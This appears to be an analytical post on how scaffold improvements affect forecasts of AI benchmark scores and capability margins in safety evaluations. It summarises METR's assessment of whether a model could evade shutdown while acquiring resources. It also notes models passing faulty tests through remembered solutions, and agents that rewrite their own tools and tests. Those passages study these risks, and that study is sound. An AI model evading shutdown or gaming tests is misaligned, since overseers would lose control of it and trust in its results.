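The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for January, but its date for reaching 90% was almost right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast rose gradually through early 2026, while the record stayed flat and then rose 13 points at once. The forecast's 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so landing within it was not very hard.

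The gap between the two forecasts matters more for counting scaffold gains than the level of either. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points, but the actual gap was 4. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reports similarly small differences. Its scaffold adds instructions to mini-SWE-agent that encourage the model to write its own tools while it works, and it beat mini-SWE-agent by 3 to 5 points with each of four models.

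The forecasters expected models in plain scaffolds to stay far behind, but those models caught up. The forecasters had warned that their data came mostly from models that didn't reason at length before answering. According to Apollo Research's 2025 summary of the paper, published under the same title, some of the team thought even the higher estimates were too conservative. For January 2026, those team members were right about the plain scaffold but wrong about the best ones.

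Faults in the benchmark make the scoring less certain. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so it could reach the January forecast of 87% only by passing some faulty tests. Models can do that if they remember the solution from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Some of the rise past 90% may therefore come from remembered solutions rather than greater skill.

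### Four ways to extend a trend

A forecaster who wants to allow for scaffolds has four main options.

| Approach | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a fixed-scaffold series | The scaffold will hold back future models no more than past ones | Every model run in one scaffold |
| Add an elicitation allowance | A better scaffold will add as much at the target date as it does now | The same series, plus some models run in a better scaffold |
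| Extend the best-system series | Models, scaffolds and run budgets will keep up their combined past pace | The best published score at each date |
| Model the parts and their interaction | Each part has a trend steady enough to extend | Old and new models run in old and new scaffolds, at several dates |

A fixed-scaffold series fails when the scaffold, rather than the model, limits scores, as CORE-Agent seemed to on the original CORE-Bench Hard. The scaffold may also change, as it did in Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade. Even mini-SWE-agent changed between versions 1 and 2, from picking commands out of the model's text to having the model make formal tool calls. SWE-bench's developers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

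An elicitation allowance corrects the level of a fixed-scaffold series, provided the allowance is recent. SWE-bench results show that an allowance can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the simple scaffold to the best public one multiplied its odds of success by 3.3. Applying that factor to Opus 4.5's fixed-scaffold score of 76.8% gives 92%, far above the actual 80.9%. In the Live-SWE-agent experiment, the factor was only 1.14 to 1.28, which would put Opus 4.5 at 79% to 81%.

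The close match is encouraging, but it is an after-the-fact check on one model. It also tests only the allowance, because it starts from the score Opus 4.5 actually got in the plain scaffold. A real forecast would have had to predict that score too.

The best-system series needs no separate adjustment for scaffolds because its scores already include their effect. But a forecaster can't tell from it which past gains will continue. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At that pace in log-odds, the best score would have taken about another 13 months to reach 90%, but it got there in less than two. Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast had a further problem because it combined runs in their own scaffold with leaderboard entries. If stronger models were more likely to have tuned scaffolds, the fitted curve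 would have been too steep.

Modelling the contributions of the model and the scaffold separately is the only approach that can show why a trend is changing. It requires experiments that vary the two independently on a fixed set of tasks, as in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). The paper notes that researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely measure how much of a gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model. A forecaster would need to repeat such experiments at several dates, and with few dates, the estimated trend in how model and scaffold interact would be mostly noise. The experiments also can't include kinds of tools that nobody has built yet.

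For most benchmarks, the best compromise seems to be a fixed-scaffold series plus an allowance for scaffold gains, estimated from the latest models. Extending the best-system series as well takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between the two is a reason to test more combinations of models and scaffolds.

### What a scaffold gain does to a forecast

Suppose a system has a two-hour time horizon, and better models double it every 5 months. A new scaffold multiplies the horizon by $A$ at once, and the scaffold's advantage then grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ months the horizon in hours is

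$$h(t) = 2 \times 2^{t/5} \times A \times g^{t/12}.$$

Without a scaffold gain, $A$ and $g$ are both 1. The table compares that case with a one-off gain of 1.5 and with a gain that starts at 1.5 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. The inputs are illustrative.

| | Horizon after a year | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold gain | 10.6 hours | 5 months | 21.6 months | 31.9 months |
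| One-off gain | 15.8 hours | 5 months | 18.7 months | 29.0 months |
| Growing gain | 23.8 hours | 4.0 months | 15.0 months | 23.3 months |

A one-off gain brings every milestone forward by the same amount, $5 \log_2 1.5 \approx 2.9$ months. If the gain keeps growing, the system reaches the 40-hour milestone (a working week) 6.6 months early and the 167-hour milestone (a working month) 8.6 months early. If later models absorb the gain, the forecast for the end of the year goes back towards 10.6 hours.

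This makes $g$ more important than $A$ for a long forecast, and harder to measure. An old model run in each year's scaffold can again serve as a baseline. If the old model's gain stays at 1.5-fold while the newest model's gain reaches 2.25-fold, better scaffolds alone can't explain the growth.

METR's published line already includes some gain from elicitation, so applying such a factor to it risks counting that gain twice. A forecaster should measure $A$ against the scaffold METR used, which was a capable one for most recent models.

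A 1.5-fold gain is also small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.2 times the estimate, which equals about 10 months of progress at a 5-month doubling time, compared with about 3 months for the scaffold gain. Much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects different systems in similar ways, so running one model in two scaffolds on the same tasks can detect a gain that would be too small to detect with two separate measurements.

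### Tracking challengers below the record

All four approaches extrapolate from results that already count, so they can miss a method that is improving quickly but doesn't yet qualify. Before 1919, for example, aircraft were getting faster but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. Forecasters can handle such methods by listing them, stating the threshold each has yet to meet, and tracking both its performance and its distance from that threshold.

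| Challenger | Threshold | What to track now |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that work without human review | Reliability | Time horizon at 80% success or higher |
| Agents that search for a better scaffold | Cost | Gain per dollar of search |
| Systems that answer questions from huge archives | Context | Scores on archives small enough to fit |
| Provers in fields where no checker exists | Tool access | Scores on similar problems that have a checker |

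Reliability is the easiest threshold to put a date on. METR measured an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. Suppose a company would let an agent do four-hour jobs unattended once it succeeds on 80% of them. Agents would need three doublings to reach four hours, which would take 15 months at 5 months per doubling. The cost of the job could then drop suddenly from a contractor's fee to an agent's, even though reliability had risen smoothly. METR's series covers clean, self-contained tasks, so agents would probably reach the threshold later on messier work.

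Self-improving coding agents show why the challenger's performance matters as much as its threshold. Earlier agents rewrote their scaffolds over long trial runs before starting the real tasks. Xia and colleagues cite a cost of about \$22,000 for one run of the Darwin-Gödel Machine, which took 1,231 hours. A successor needed 512 hours. Live-SWE-agent needed no trial runs because it creates its tools during the task. It solved 65.0% of a 60-problem sample, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin-Gödel Machine.

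The cost barrier had almost disappeared, but no large jump followed, because agents that made their own tools scored only a few points higher than the same models in a plain scaffold. Anyone tracking scores as well as costs could have seen this.

### Allowances in safety assessments

A safety evaluator has to consider what people will be able to do with a model after the test. Users can put a released model in a better scaffold the day someone publishes one, without waiting for a new training run.

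Evaluators can build a margin into their forecasts, as METR did in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or evade shutdown while acquiring resources. It measured the model's 50% time horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models. For each sample, it extended the trend as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI already had better models internally. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

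METR believed that most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. Its argument relied partly on experience showing that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks.

That fivefold margin has no separate term for scaffolds, which METR dealt with by testing alternatives. The model's estimated horizon was below an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the model also seemed to do worse in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction than in METR's own. These runs did not use exactly the same tasks as the main test. METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

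OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. Such an assurance is valuable because a developer may know techniques that an outside evaluator would take months to find. But it covers only techniques known at the time, and the projection extended another six months.

A later scaffold that added a 1.5-fold gain would raise the projection from 13 hours 25 minutes to just over 20 hours, which reaches METR's outer bound. This may partly double-count scaffold gains, because METR's growth rates come from past systems whose scaffolds were also improving. METR's conclusion would probably still hold, since it considered 20 hours safe as well. A second gain of the same size would be harder to dismiss. It would also be harder to check afterwards, because METR now regards measurements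 above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks.

The right allowance also depends on how long it has to last. If scaffolds improve a model's horizon 1.5-fold a year, an evaluator who retests a hosted model every six months needs to allow for a factor of about 1.2 between tests, and the developer can still restrict access if a retest goes badly. Nobody can recall open weights, so their allowance has to cover a longer period. Over three years, the same growth comes to a factor of about 3.4.

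Retesting on a fixed schedule could still miss a sudden improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that rules for self-improving AI too often depend only on whether the model has been retrained. If an agent can rewrite its own tools, tests and way of dividing up tasks, it may be able to solve a wider range of problems while its weights stay frozen, so he proposes that audits also track changes to the scaffold. He expects a frozen model to reach a ceiling eventually, but not to behave steadily before then. He describes an experiment to test this but does not run it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Auditing major scaffold changes still seems sensible, at least for agents that can edit their own software.

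### How large should an allowance be?

The main argument against large allowances for scaffolds is that tests have often found no big gains over good simple ones. METR (2026) found no clear benefit from Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or from Codex with GPT-5. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, commercial scaffolds did worse than mini-SWE-agent, so an allowance based on those results would be negative. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

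Allowances that are too large also cause problems. At a 5-month doubling time, a fivefold allowance for scaffolds alone would treat every model as nearly a year more advanced than its test results indicated. A developer might then delay a useful model because of a danger that is still some way off. If the allowance was a guess, the test results would have little influence on the decision.

However, commercial scaffolds are a poor guide to the most a model can do, because their developers also care about speed, price and working with a user. On the same leaderboard, Opus 4.8 took 2 minutes 15 seconds and \$0.67 per task in Claude Code, compared with 9 minutes 27 seconds and \$1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. For many customers, losing 3 points of accuracy is worth it to pay about a third as much, but an attacker with one valuable target would choose the more accurate scaffold.

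Large gains do occur on other tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that context management, memory and teams of subagents together added almost 15 points on a test of deep research. CAIS measured an even larger gain, about 25 points, for GPT-5 in Codex. None of these comparisons includes scaffolds that people will invent next year.

The evidence favours setting a separate allowance for scaffold and tool gains for each kind of task. For short coding jobs in a scaffold that already lets the model run code and read errors, the best estimate of the gain for current models is close to zero, though a cautious scenario could reasonably assume a 1.5-fold increase in the time horizon. The allowance should be larger for long research tasks and based on paired runs of the newest models. Forecasters should use the middle of the measured range, and safety evaluators should use the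 upper end.

Multiplying a score by an allowance for scaffold gains doesn't work when the plain scaffold scores zero, as it does with GPT-5 on document sets too large for its context. The evaluator has to supply the missing tool and rerun the test.
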